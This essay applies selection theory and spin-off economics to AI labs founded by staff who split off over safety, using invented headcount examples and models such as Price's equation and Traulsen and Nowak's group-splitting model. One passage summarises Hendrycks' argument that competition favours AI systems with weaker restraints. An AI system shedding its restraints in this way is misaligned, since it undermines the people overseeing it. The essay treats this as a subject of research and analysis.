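# AI labs founded by splitting off over safety: inheritance, drift and competition

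## What it would mean for an AI lab to reproduce

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models. Some of the best-known labs began with a split, in which part of an older lab's staff left together and founded a new organisation while the old one carried on. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners. Both sets of founders gave safety as a main reason, meaning they wanted to keep very capable AI systems from doing grave harm.

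Did concern for safety pass into the new labs with their founders? If it did, has it lasted as those labs hired strangers and took outside money? And has it become more common among AI labs as a whole, less common, or neither?

Biologists ask similar questions about groups of animals, and anthropologists ask them about villages, churches and fishing crews. Borrowing their methods requires treating a split as a kind of reproduction, with OpenAI as a parent lab and Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence as its offspring. The offspring are also safety-founded labs, a label that describes what their founders claimed at the start and implies nothing about how the labs have behaved since. The biological comparison can mislead, and some of the people who know it best have warned against it. It is useful because it sets conditions that a particular case can fail to meet.

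### Lewontin's conditions

The usual starting point is a short list that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, drew out of Darwin's theory. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. In paraphrase:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
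3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness).

If all of these conditions hold, the population will change. Inheritance doesn't have to be genetic. A correlation between parent and offspring is enough, and Lewontin says explicitly that culture can supply it. Competitors also don't need to fight over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. The same applies to AI labs, whose market has been growing. OpenAI and Anthropic could both expand every year, and one type of lab would still come to make up more of the industry if it expanded faster.

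Lewontin also allows whole groups to be treated as the individuals, in which case a group's trait is the mix of traits among its members. Smith, an epidemiologist, reviews the research on competition between human groups in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) and restates the conditions for groups. Cultural differences must cause groups to behave differently, some of those differences must persist, and some must explain why certain groups succeed.

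Variation among labs means that some have more of the trait than others. The first difficulty is that "concern for safety" could mean several things, such as the share of staff who would delay a product over a safety worry, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, or a set of written commitments. A lab might score high on one and low on another, so anyone claiming that the trait was passed on has to say which version they mean.

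Differential fitness means that how much of the trait a lab has affects how likely it is to survive, how fast it grows or how many new labs it gives rise to. The effect can be positive or negative. If caution slows a lab down, for example, careful labs lose ground and selection works against caution.

Inheritance is awkward to apply to labs that split off over safety. Offspring ordinarily resemble their parents, but people who leave a lab over safety think it lacks something, and they would have failed if their new lab closely resembled the old one in that respect. The trait has to come from the faction that left. Lewontin allows for this, noting that a colony with a small number of founders may deviate significantly from the population it came from, which biologists call a founder effect. When like-minded people leave together (an assortative split), the difference is larger than chance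 would make it. He also defines group reproduction as "the budding off of new colonies with the same characteristic property" whose evolution one wants to explain. On that definition, the founding of Anthropic reproduced concern for safety only if a recognisable part of OpenAI already had it and Anthropic had it afterwards. A stricter test would need another generation, to see whether labs founded by people who left Anthropic resemble it more than they resemble other labs.

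Not everyone accepts that the list applies this broadly, and Lewontin later had doubts. *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts how he and Joseph Fracchia objected to treating something like the idea of monotheism as a unit of culture. They asked how anyone would count such units in a population and what their laws of inheritance would be, and they thought that no single law could explain all historical change. Marcus Feldman replied by defending observable units and left out the grand ideas. The phrase "concern for safety" is closer to monotheism, while a published rule that a lab will test a model for dangerous abilities before release is much closer to what Feldman had in mind, so the more specific versions of the trait are the ones worth tracking. *Hanging on to the Edges* takes the milder view that cultural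 cases resemble the genetic one to different degrees, so a pattern that fits one of them well may fit another badly.

Any selection among AI labs has also been limited by how few labs have started or died. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* quotes Fisher, a founder of population genetics, playing down selection among species because few closely related species compete and each lasts a very long time. Lewontin likewise ties the speed of selection among groups to how often whole groups die or bud off new ones. He gives a case where that rate was extreme. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, it at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Over the following years it grew milder, although a mild strain had no advantage over a deadly one inside any given rabbit. Each rabbit housed a separate population of virus, and mosquitoes carried the virus between rabbits.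 Mosquitoes do not bite dead rabbits, so the populations that killed their host quickly died with it. Only a handful of labs compete at the front of AI, and they die far less often than those virus populations did, so luck will account for a good deal of what happens to any one lab.

### Two ways to count success

A group's "fitness" can mean how many people it and its offspring contain or how many new groups it produces, and a lab can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Suppose lab X grows from 100 staff to 1,000 and nobody ever leaves to found another lab. Lab Y stays at 100 staff, but four times a group of 20 leaves to found a new lab and Y hires replacements. X then has 1,000 people, against 180 for Y and its offspring together, but Y has produced four new labs and X none.

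Biologists have argued for decades over how to count a group's reproduction. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* repeats an example from Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, in which one group produces twelve offspring in four groups of three and another produces twelve in three groups of four. The two are tied if we count offspring, but the first is ahead if we count groups. The paper resolves this by counting expected long-run contribution to later generations. A group's value is then the sum of its members' values, so both methods give the same total. This is sound in theory, but even the oldest AI labs are too young for anyone to observe their long-run contribution, so a writer has to say which short-run count they are using.

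The choice of measure affects which lab matters most. Someone who wants to know how much of the most advanced AI work is carefully managed should count staff, computing power or revenue, and by those measures lab X matters most. Someone interested in how many independent organisations hold a view about safety should count labs. Counting labs gives the odd result that a lab reproduces very successfully if its dissenters keep leaving to start new ones, even though each departure is a loss to it. Lewontin's definition of reproduction makes this less odd, because the new labs count as copies of the old one only for traits they share with it. OpenAI may have passed on its methods for training large models to its offspring, but very little of its attitude to risk.

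### Growth, copying and drift

A trait can spread between groups vertically or horizontally. In vertical inheritance, a parent passes a trait to its offspring, as when founders carry their habits into a new lab. In horizontal copying, existing labs pick up traits from each other by imitation, by hiring each other's staff, or by adopting the same rules. Animal genes spread almost entirely vertically. Institutional knowledge spreads both ways, according to *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a preprint that applies selection theory to firms using AI.

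The difference is easiest to see in a study of lobster fishing. In Maine, lobster fishers belong to "harbor gangs" of between eight and about fifty boats, which defend stretches of sea that they do not legally own. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, point out that a radio antenna is visible to anyone on the water, so neighbouring gangs can copy it. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it might still spread if gangs without one tend to go under while gangs with one expand. Waring and Acheson also describe one gang's practices winning by force. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the bay's mouth, and after years of cut lines they had turned it into shared ground. The evidence that gangs imitate each other is thinner. Waring and Acheson think it extremely likely but admit they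 found no direct proof.

An AI lab's displayed safety, such as a published safety policy, can differ from its safety practice, such as what a team does when a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch. Copying will tend to spread displayed safety much more easily than practice. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* (Kline, Waring and Salerno, 2017) describes industry-wide copying of sustainability labels for consumer goods, which included the spread of "natural" and "sustainable" claims better known as greenwashing. Stated norms and conduct can also differ where no marketing is involved. Smith reports that the Mukogodo of Kenya state a preference for sons, probably a norm borrowed from higher-status neighbours, while parents in practice invest more in daughters.

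Drift works against both routes. Evolutionary biologists use the word for change by chance alone, but for labs it is more useful to include any movement away from the founding traits, since outsiders can seldom tell chance from pressure. Hiring is one cause. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that migration wears down the differences between groups when newcomers keep their old ways. Lewontin makes a similar point about cooperative groups, where a few selfish immigrants can set off rapid change in the wrong direction. A lab that grows from a dozen like-minded founders to many hundreds of employees, most of them from other technology companies, is exposed to the same process unless it selects or trains newcomers carefully.

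Invented figures for two labs show how growth, copying and drift combine. The trait here is the share of staff who work on safety.

| What happens | Lab A | Lab B | Share across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 staff, 30% | 100 staff, 10% | 20% |
| A triples in size | 300 staff, 30% | 100 staff, 10% | 25% |
| B copies A in part | 100 staff, 30% | 100 staff, 20% | 25% |
| A triples and drifts | 300 staff, 15% | 100 staff, 10% | 13.75% |

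Growth and copying lead to the same 25%, so an industry average cannot show which of them was at work. In the last row the more careful lab won the race for size and the industry still became less careful. An equation of the geneticist George Price, which Harré carries over to firms, separates the parts. In its general form it reads:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a lab's level of the trait, w is the factor by which the lab grows, Δ marks a change, and both a bar and E denote an average over labs. The covariance term measures selection, meaning that high-trait labs grow faster. The other term covers changes inside the labs, including copying and drift, and gives more weight to labs that grew. For the last row of the table, after division by the average growth factor of 2, selection adds 5 percentage points and drift subtracts 11.25. As Harré says, the equation rests only on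 covariances and assumes no cause, so a positive covariance term would not prove that lab A grew because of its safety work.

### What would count against the idea

The idea that AI labs reproduce is doubtful if offspring labs turn out no different from their parents. If Anthropic at its founding handled risk much as OpenAI did, its staff left with a grievance or an ambition but no distinct trait. The idea is also doubtful if there was a difference but it disappeared within a few years, though it matters which lab changed. If the offspring drifted back towards the parent, inheritance was weak. If the parent copied the offspring, the trait spread, but not through reproduction. Rules imposed from outside could also have made the labs converge.

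Finding that a lab's growth had nothing to do with the trait would most damage the hope that careful labs will win out. A safety-founded lab might grow very fast because it hired good engineers or sold a product that programmers liked. Kline and colleagues warn against the common mistake of seeing a trait that benefits a group and assuming that selection put it there. Selection requires that the trait spread because of the benefit, and by more than chance would allow.

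A negative relation between a lab's caution and its reproduction would still satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but selection would then work against caution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects something similar for AI systems: companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones, and systems with weaker restraints tend to outperform those with stronger restraints. He analyzes AI systems and does not treat labs as groups that reproduce, so his argument does not settle whether careful labs shrink, but it gives a reason why they might.

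The evidence on all this is uneven. Formal models can show which outcomes follow from stated assumptions, but not whether real labs meet them. Experiments can isolate a cause, but in groups much simpler than a company. Researchers can compare many cases of firms spinning off and of villages and churches splitting, but too few AI labs have split for such a comparison, and a village is a poor stand-in for a software business. Case histories, contracts and company documents can show who left, what the law allowed them to do, and which promises their new lab kept. Ratings and market data can help test whether the trait is linked to growth, but they mostly measure the safety that labs display.

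## Models of groups that reproduce by splitting

### Traulsen and Nowak's model

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built one of the simplest models in which groups reproduce by splitting. They wanted to know when a habit that helps a group but harms the individual would spread. Individuals with the habit are cooperators and all others are defectors. In each encounter within a group, a cooperator loses an amount c and the other individual gains an amount b. A defector loses nothing but still gains b from each cooperator it meets. Individuals with higher average payoffs reproduce faster.

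The model repeats these steps:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces. Higher payoffs give a better chance of being the one.
2. The newcomer has the same type as its parent and joins the same group.
3. If the group has now reached its maximum size n, it may split. Its members then scatter at random between two new groups, and some other group disappears, so that the number of groups stays at m. If the group does not split, one of its members dies.

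Nobody in this model chooses between groups. Cooperative groups grow faster because their members do better, so they reach the splitting size more often, and selection between groups is a by-product. Traulsen and Nowak's result is that group selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here, "favours" means that a lone cooperator among defectors has a better chance of eventually taking over the whole population than it would if its type made no difference.

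The condition rests on simplifying assumptions: payoffs have only a slight effect on who reproduces, there are many groups, and splits are rare compared with births and deaths inside groups. Because splits are rare, one type has normally replaced the other inside a group before that group splits. A lone cooperator therefore has to win two contests, and we can work out each separately. Inside its own group it is at a disadvantage, since it pays c and cannot help itself, while every defector can receive help from every cooperator. If cooperators take over the group anyway, their group has an advantage of b − c per member over groups of defectors. Putting the two contests together, cooperators come out ahead if

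(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). The shorter formula leaves out the 2, which hardly matters when there are many groups but matters a good deal when there are few.

| Groups (m) | Maximum size (n) | b/c needed, short formula | b/c needed, with m − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 201 | 334 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 4.3 |

A handful of large AI labs resembles the middle row. Suppose an engineer who habitually reruns doubtful safety tests loses one unit of whatever gets people promoted. Her colleagues would have to gain more than 200 units from the habit for competition between labs to preserve it despite competition inside them. With only two labs, no benefit is large enough, because the b terms cancel out of the inequality above. So the model gives little reason to expect that competition among a few big labs will preserve a habit that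 each of them punishes in its own staff. If managers instead promote the engineer for the extra tests, c falls towards zero and the threshold stops mattering.

Staff are an imperfect match for the model's members, however. They don't produce new staff of their own type; the lab hires people, who resemble existing staff only if recruiters select for similarity or friends refer them. Staff also have very unequal influence. If a leadership team of ten decides how a lab handles risk, the last row of the table is a better guide than the middle one, and its threshold is far easier to meet. Also, unlike in the model, no lab has to close when a new one is founded.

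The model fits AI labs worst in its treatment of b, the benefit of cooperation, which goes to other members of the group and makes the group grow. Much of the benefit of AI safety goes to the public instead. A lab that delays a dangerous product may spare millions of people some harm and gain nothing itself. In that case b is close to zero, and caution loses in the model whatever the size and number of labs. Safety work that also makes a product more reliable or attracts better staff does benefit the lab, so it counts toward b.

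### Rivals that resemble each other

Traulsen and Nowak let every group compete equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen drop that assumption in *The cancellation effect at the group level* and place m groups in a ring. In each period, an individual reproduces, a group produces an identical copy of itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups trade places. They compare two versions of the model. In one, the new group replaces a neighbour, and in the other it can replace any group.

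Local competition makes cooperation harder to sustain whenever there are more than three groups. New groups settle near their parents, so a cooperative group tends to have cooperative neighbours, which are hard to outgrow. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this the cancellation effect. It can be large at intermediate levels of migration, but it vanishes when almost nobody migrates between groups or when migration mixes them thoroughly. In both versions, bigger groups and more migration raise the threshold for cooperation, while having more groups lowers it, as in the earlier model.

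For AI labs, the relevant neighbours are rivals for the same researchers, customers and investors. If two safety-founded labs compete mainly with each other for safety researchers, one lab's gain is the other's loss and the industry is no safer. This offsetting should be weaker just after a split over safety, because the new lab's closest rival is then the lab its founders disagreed with.

### An assortative split in numbers

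How a group divides hardly matters in either model. Traulsen and Nowak's groups are nearly always uniform by the time they split, and Akdeniz and van Veelen's groups produce complete copies of themselves. A real lab splits while its staff still disagree, so who leaves matters a great deal.

An invented lab has 100 people, 20 of them safety-minded. Twelve people, 9 of them safety-minded, leave to found a new lab. The new lab is 75% safety-minded. The parent keeps 11 safety-minded people among 88, or 12.5%. It has lost 12% of its staff but 45% of its safety-minded staff. The share across both labs is still 20%, because nobody has changed their mind.

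The split has changed how the variation is arranged. With a share of 0.2, the variance among individuals (a measure of how much they differ) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The part that lies between the two labs is

0.12 × (0.75 − 0.20)² + 0.88 × (0.125 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.041

or about 26% of the total. Before the split it was zero. This matters because selection between labs can only act on differences between labs.

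If the 12 had left at random, the new lab would have had 2.4 safety-minded founders on average, and only about 1% of the variance would lie between the labs. A random draw of 12 would include 9 or more safety-minded people about once in 73,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for a split this lopsided. Like-minded people leave together because they talk to each other, trust each other and often share a grievance. Sometimes they are also relatives. Some villages divide along family lines, and the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei.

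How much does that sorting help a costly habit? Khan, in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, explains an answer that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in a paper of the same name. An altruist gives up k units of its own reproductive success and adds K units to the rest of its group. Hamilton split the Price equation into selection between groups and selection within them. If groups form at random, altruism declines however large K is. If like joins with like, altruism can spread, provided that

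K/k > 1/F

where F is the correlation between two random members of the same group. In the invented split, the average safety-minded employee finds that 39% of their colleagues share their view, while for everybody else the figure is 15%. The difference gives an F of about 0.24, so the habit would spread if it brought colleagues a little over four times what it cost. That's a much lower bar than 200.

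The effect of this sorting is also temporary. Hamilton's groups disperse and form again, so the sorting has to happen each time. A lab sorts its people once, at the founding, and then starts hiring. That exposes it to the selfish newcomers Lewontin warned about, and the damage can take time to appear. Khan points out that a group of altruists may keep growing for a while after the first selfish outsider joins, even as the altruists' share of the group falls.

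### What hiring does to the result

Suppose the offspring grows tenfold and the parent threefold. The outcome depends almost entirely on whom they hire.

| | Parent | Offspring | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 staff, 20% | none | 20% |
| Just after it | 88 staff, 12.5% | 12 staff, 75% | 20% |
| After growth, if each lab keeps its share | 264 staff, 12.5% | 120 staff, 75% | 32% |
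| After growth, if 10% of new hires are safety-minded | 264 staff, 10.8% | 120 staff, 16.5% | 12.6% |

In the third row, the more careful lab has grown faster and raised the total by 12 points. In the last row it has grown just as fast, but the total has fallen below where it began. In terms of Price's equation, selection adds 12 points in both rows, but in the last row hiring then subtracts more than 19.

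Hiring alone can produce the offspring's fall from 75% to 16.5%, without pressure from investors or anyone changing their mind. When a lab has grown by a factor g, founders hold only 1/g of its places. If the founding share is s and the share among new hires is h, the later share is s/g + h(1 − 1/g). With s = 75% and h = 10%, at tenfold growth the founders contribute 7.5 points and the hires 9. At a hundredfold, the founders contribute less than one point, and the lab's share is almost the same as that of the pool it hires from.

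The split does not affect the last row. If the original lab had stayed together and grown to 384 people from the same pool, its share would also have been 12.6%. A split changes the overall mix only if it changes who gets hired, how fast careful labs grow, or what people think after they join.

The offspring can hold the total share of safety-minded staff at 20% through selective hiring. If 10% of the parent's new hires are still safety-minded, about 36% of the offspring's must be. The offspring's own share would then drop to about 40%, which outsiders might well call a betrayal of its founding, although the industry as a whole would be no worse. But selective hiring by the offspring may also leave fewer safety-minded people for the parent to hire. If both draw on the same 1,000 candidates and the offspring picks first, the total comes to 18.5%.

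Alternatively, the lab could persuade newcomers to care about safety. The arithmetic assumes that people's concern for safety never changes after they join, which is surely too rigid, since training, example and the fear of looking reckless all affect how people work. Still, an offspring that hired at 10% would have to persuade about 70% of its unconvinced staff to get back to 75%. Very fast growth makes that harder, because the people who would do the persuading soon become a small minority.

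Headcount also understates the founders' influence. If the 9 safety-minded founders run the lab, choose its managers and write its rules, their views could shape decisions long after their share of the staff has shrunk. In that case, the trait to measure would be something like the share of launch decisions that safety-minded people control.

### Founder effects, including accidental ones

A founder effect can arise by chance as well as from a lopsided founding team. If 12 people are drawn at random from the same lab of 100, there is about a 6% chance that none of them is safety-minded, and about a 6% chance that five or more are, which is at least double the parent's share. Smaller teams tend to differ more from the parent lab by chance. A random team of three, the number of founders Safe Superintelligence had, would include no safety-minded person about half the time, and otherwise would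 be at least 33% safety-minded.

The founders did not leave at random, but chance still affects traits unrelated to their reasons for leaving. Suppose only 5 of the original 100 people know how to protect a trained model from theft. If this skill is unrelated to the leavers' views on safety, a team of 12 has a 52% chance of including none of the five. A lab founded for safety could then open with weaker security than its parent, even though nobody decided that security was unimportant. Chance also affects which habits the new lab inherits, such as writing everything down, publishing quickly or distrusting lawyers.

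This makes it hard to infer causes by comparing two labs. If Anthropic differs from OpenAI in twenty ways, some of those differences reflect the dispute and others reflect who happened to be friends with whom. There have been too few splits to average out the accidental differences, so it helps to ask whether a difference is close to the founders' stated reasons for leaving and whether later hires keep it up. Accidental differences shrink as founders become a smaller share of the lab, unless the lab has written them into its procedures or keeps hiring people who fit them.

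### Whether a lab split counts as reproduction

The arithmetic so far has counted people, not new labs. The philosopher Pigliucci, following Okasha, calls a count of members fitness-1 and a count of new groups fitness-2. Only fitness-2 requires that a lab can have offspring that resemble it.

A model's success also wouldn't show whether labs have offspring. The biologist Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed that models that treat groups as having their own fitness are mathematically equivalent to models that don't. One could describe the same events as competition between labs or as competition between people whose prospects depend on their colleagues. Biologists still disagree about what each description is good for, a question that *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) addresses.

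The question therefore needs criteria. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, begins with an everyday notion of reproduction, which has these marks:

- a new individual comes into existence
- specific earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it
- parent and offspring are of the same kind, broadly understood

The marks distinguish reproduction from growth, from things that arise without definite parents, and from waste and artefacts. Anthropic meets them fairly easily because it is a separate company with its own staff and money, came out of OpenAI and, like OpenAI, trains large AI models. An OpenAI office in another city would fail the first mark because opening one is growth.

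The marks are hard to apply in nature, though. A single aspen plant with one root system can look like hundreds of trees. Strawberries send out runners that root, break off and live alone, yet some botanists count the whole scattered clone as one individual that has grown. Godfrey-Smith raises the same difficulty for groups, asking whether a buffalo herd that grows and splits has reproduced, or only the buffalo have. If we say only the buffalo have, we could equally say that a human birth is only cells reproducing and arranging themselves in a certain way.

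Godfrey-Smith concludes that reproduction comes in degrees, along several dimensions. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss many of these dimensions in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of his book with his replies. Dennett notes that humans score high on all the reproductive dimensions, while aspens and buffalo herds do not. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, apply the same scheme to AI systems and technology markets and emphasize two further dimensions, copying between lineages and deliberate design. They do not discuss labs that split, but the scheme applies to them too.

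| Dimension | Clear case of Darwinian reproduction | A lab split |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | New individual starts from one cell | Starts from a small team, then hires strangers |
| Specialised reproductive parts | Only eggs and sperm pass on genes | Any group of staff can leave, but few could raise the money |
| Integration | Parts cannot live without the whole | Departments need each other, but staff can work elsewhere |
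| Fidelity of inheritance | Offspring closely resemble parents | Probably good for technical methods, uncertain for attitudes to risk |
| Success due to own traits | Differences in fitness come from the individual | Partly, with a large role for funding and timing |
| Blindness | Nobody plans the variation or the selection | Founders design the lab, and investors and customers choose |

A company is much better integrated than a buffalo herd, and a founding team is a bottleneck, though a wide one. On the other dimensions, a lab split is a marginal case. Dennett explains why this matters. If inheritance is too inaccurate, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate. If success depends little on a lab's own character, selection is close to random and the outcome is drift.

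Boudry and Friederich think it matters most whether selection is blind. Replying to Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI systems, they compare today's systems to domesticated animals, whose breeders can select for meekness. Competition between companies can likewise reward safety if the people choosing between them want it. Airlines became much safer while competing for passengers, helped by regulation and the threat of lawsuits, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. We therefore can't use a group selection model to predict whether careful labs will multiply until we know what customers, investors and governments reward. Founders can also deliberately build a lab unlike the one they left.

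### Objections

OpenAI's survival doesn't rule out calling the split reproduction, since parents normally survive. Corals fragment and strawberries send out runners without dying, and Godfrey-Smith's marks do not require the parent to disappear. A lab split is unusual in its effect on the parent. A strawberry plant has the same genes after it puts out a runner, whereas the invented lab went from 20% safety-minded to 12.5%. If OpenAI's departures were roughly as lopsided, comparing Anthropic with later OpenAI mixes up inheritance with the split's effect on OpenAI. The proper comparison is with OpenAI shortly before the departures and with the faction that left.

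The small number of labs is a more serious problem, although it counts against selection more than against reproduction. In the group-level half of Traulsen and Nowak's model, applied here to labs, each new lab displaces an existing one at random. If one of five labs has a trait that makes it split 10% faster than the others, labs with that trait eventually replace all the others about 24% of the time, compared with 20% if the trait made no difference. With 100 labs the figures are about 9% and 1%, a much clearer advantage. With only five labs, chance obscures a modest advantage, so if safety-founded labs did come to dominate, that alone would be weak evidence that safety helped them.

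A lab's parents are also hard to identify. Its founders may come from several companies, and within a few years most of the staff will have come from elsewhere. Godfrey-Smith's examples show that mixed origins need not rule out reproduction. Marmoset twins exchange cells in the womb, so each is born with cells from two genetic individuals, yet their mother has clearly reproduced. Biofilms, the communities that bacteria build on surfaces, are a harder case. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) point out that biofilms have no bottleneck and no clear parents, yet go through repeatable life cycles, and argue that Godfrey-Smith's account is too restrictive if it excludes them. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2016) add that traits pass from earlier biofilms to later ones even though each forms by cells coming together, but leave open whether this is inheritance.

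That reply shows that traits can persist across a series of groups without neat family lines, but fitness-2 involves counting each lab's offspring, and a lab with six parents is hard to credit to any one of them. One could divide the credit, so that a lab with 9 of its 12 founders from OpenAI counts as three-quarters of an OpenAI offspring, but the result would depend on whether one counted founders, early staff or money. For Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, the problem is mild at the founding and grows with every year of hiring.

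Frequent copying weakens selection between labs the most. Boudry and Friederich observe that companies constantly borrow from competitors, and that natural selection acts more weakly on lineages the more they exchange. Movement of staff between labs has the same effect. In the invented split, if three of the offspring's safety-minded founders went back to the parent and three of the parent's other staff replaced them, the share of variance between the labs would fall from 26% to under 8%, leaving very little for selection between labs to act on.

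Biologists can still trace the ancestry of bacteria, however, even though bacteria constantly swap genes, because some genes move much less readily than others. The same approach could work for labs, one trait at a time. A published safety policy is easy to copy, so its presence at both OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of descent. Better evidence would be a shared practice that outsiders cannot see and that depends on people who have worked together, such as how a team argues about an ambiguous test result. If offspring labs share such practices with the faction that founded them, and rivals that hired nobody from that faction lack them, descent is a more likely explanation than copying.

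## Economic models of why dissenters leave and what an extra lab does to a race

Traulsen and Nowak's groups split when they fill up, whereas people choose to leave an AI lab. The economists Klepper and Thompson model that kind of choice in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009). They start from the histories of leading firms in cars, semiconductors and lasers, many of which were founded after a quarrel. At Olds Motor Works, for instance, the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car, lost the owners' support at the last minute, and left to found a company with money from another car maker.

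### When a manager leaves

Klepper and Thompson's firm has to choose a strategy, which they treat as a number x. Some value θ would be best, but nobody knows what it is. The firm is worth

A − (θ − x)²

where A is its value if it gets the strategy exactly right. In every period each manager receives new evidence about θ and tells the others her estimate. The firm then adopts a weighted average of the estimates, with weights that reflect each manager's influence. A manager's disagreement, Δ, is the distance between her own estimate and that average. By her reckoning, the firm loses Δ² by not following her advice. Founding a new firm costs k, and she leaves as soon as Δ² reaches k.

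Suppose a lab is deciding what percentage of its computing power should go to safety research. The head of research has evidence that points to 10%, and the chief executive has evidence that points to 0%. Her evidence deserves four times the weight of his, but he thinks the two are equally good. Even after they tell each other everything, she favors 8% and he favors 5%.

If they have equal influence, the lab settles on 6.5%. Her gap is 1.5 points, which squares to 2.25. That is below k = 4, so she stays. Then a reorganisation cuts her influence to one sixth and the lab chooses 5.5%. Her gap is now 2.5 points, which squares to 6.25, so she leaves, even though neither of them has learned anything new or changed their mind. Klepper and Thompson think takeovers and new chief executives often trigger spin-offs by reducing the influence of existing managers.

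Cheap venture money lowers k, because investors bear much of the cost of founding. If k falls from 4 to 2, the head of research leaves even with a gap of 1.5. A frontier AI lab is very expensive to found, but k counts only the cost to the person leaving, so it may be low for a well-known researcher whom investors are eager to fund. Contracts that penalise leaving raise k. A wave of splits can therefore happen because money has become easier to raise, even if disagreements are no worse than before.

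Under this rule, managers act a little too soon, because when Δ² has only just reached k, they would do better to wait and see whether the next round of evidence closes the gap. Klepper and Thompson ignore this to keep the mathematics manageable, a simplification they say is common among researchers.

### Why talking doesn't end the disagreement

In the example, honest conversation shrank a gap of 10 points to 3, but normally it would have closed the gap. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, and later work extended this to people who take turns announcing their estimates. Each person treats the other's estimate as evidence and revises their own until the two agree. If the chief executive had known how good the head of research's evidence was, he would have ended up at 8% too.

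In Klepper and Thompson's model, disagreement persists because some managers can't recognise that a colleague has better information. One manager starts out knowing more and receives more accurate evidence afterwards, but the others treat her as no better informed than they are. Nobody leaves if no manager has this advantage, or if the better-informed manager makes all the decisions. Otherwise, the chance of a departure rises in the firm's early years as opinions form, then falls as everyone's evidence converges on θ. This rise and fall matches the pattern in several industries.

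This assumption also means that the person who leaves knows more, so her new firm tends to do better than the old one, a result that Klepper and Thompson admit is "virtually built into the model". Other models explain the same departures by overconfidence, with every manager giving too much weight to his or her own evidence. An outsider who sees a group leave can't tell which explanation is correct. The founding of a lab over safety is therefore evidence that its founders disagreed strongly with their employer, but much weaker evidence that they understood the risks better.

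### Disputes about values and about risk

The managers in Klepper and Thompson's model share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. But people can also disagree when they have all the facts. One might accept a 5% chance of disaster in return for curing many diseases, while another would not. In the model's terms, they have different values of θ. The rule for leaving still works, but more evidence doesn't shrink the gap, so departures needn't become less frequent as the firm ages.

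A dispute over values also makes the timing of a split harder to explain. If both sides knew from the start that they wanted different things, it is odd that they joined the same lab. Something must have changed since, such as their influence, the cost of leaving or the lab's direction. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, model a change of direction. Some managers leave because the firm won't switch to a new technology, and others leave because it does. The second group founds a firm to continue with the old technology. Safety-minded staff who think their lab has abandoned its original purpose would fit this second group, and the lab they found should be more like the parent lab before it changed.

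Disputes over risk are partly factual, since there is some true probability that a given system causes a catastrophe. But labs can't estimate that probability by observing many catastrophes. Evidence comes slowly and indirectly, so people's starting beliefs matter for much longer than they would in a dispute about something easy to test, like a car engine.

The model fits AI labs worst after the dissenter leaves. In Klepper and Thompson's account, leaving solves her problem, because her new firm follows her strategy and her old firm's mistakes no longer affect her. They deliberately leave out competition between the two firms. Someone who fears a catastrophe that would harm everyone is still exposed to what the old lab does, and she has given up her say in it. Before the reorganisation, the lab in the example spent 6.5% of its computing power on safety. Once she leaves, that drops to the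 chief executive's 5%. Relative to her own estimate of 8%, the lab's squared error rises from 2.25 to 9. She might still be right to go, but only if her new lab does enough good to make up for this.

### Other reasons to leave

Economists had three older explanations for spin-offs, and Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, argue against each of them.

An employee may keep a discovery secret because the employer can't credibly promise to pay for it. In the leading spin-offs, however, the employer often knew about the idea and didn't want it.

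A firm may know about an idea and neglect it because the idea would reduce existing sales or because the firm is unable to judge it. Klepper and Thompson reply that most employees could understand a commercial reason for rejecting their idea and would not be so frustrated by it. Firms that are bad at judging ideas should also be less successful, yet successful firms have more spin-offs.

Lastly, employees may leave because they have learned a profitable business on the job and can set up the same business for themselves. But the leading spin-offs tended to pursue ideas their parents had turned down. Employees also often leave after a takeover by a firm from another industry, even though the takeover teaches them little about their own industry.

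These replies draw mostly on accounts by founders of prominent firms, who may prefer to remember leaving over a principled disagreement. Klepper and Thompson concede that there is surely no single motive. For AI labs the explanations are hard to separate. A lab founded over safety that trains the same kind of models by the same methods as its parent fits the learning account well. It could also fit the neglected-idea account, since safety testing delays the products that bring in the parent's revenue. Supporting the disagreement account requires evidence that the founders argued for a different policy inside the old lab and lost.

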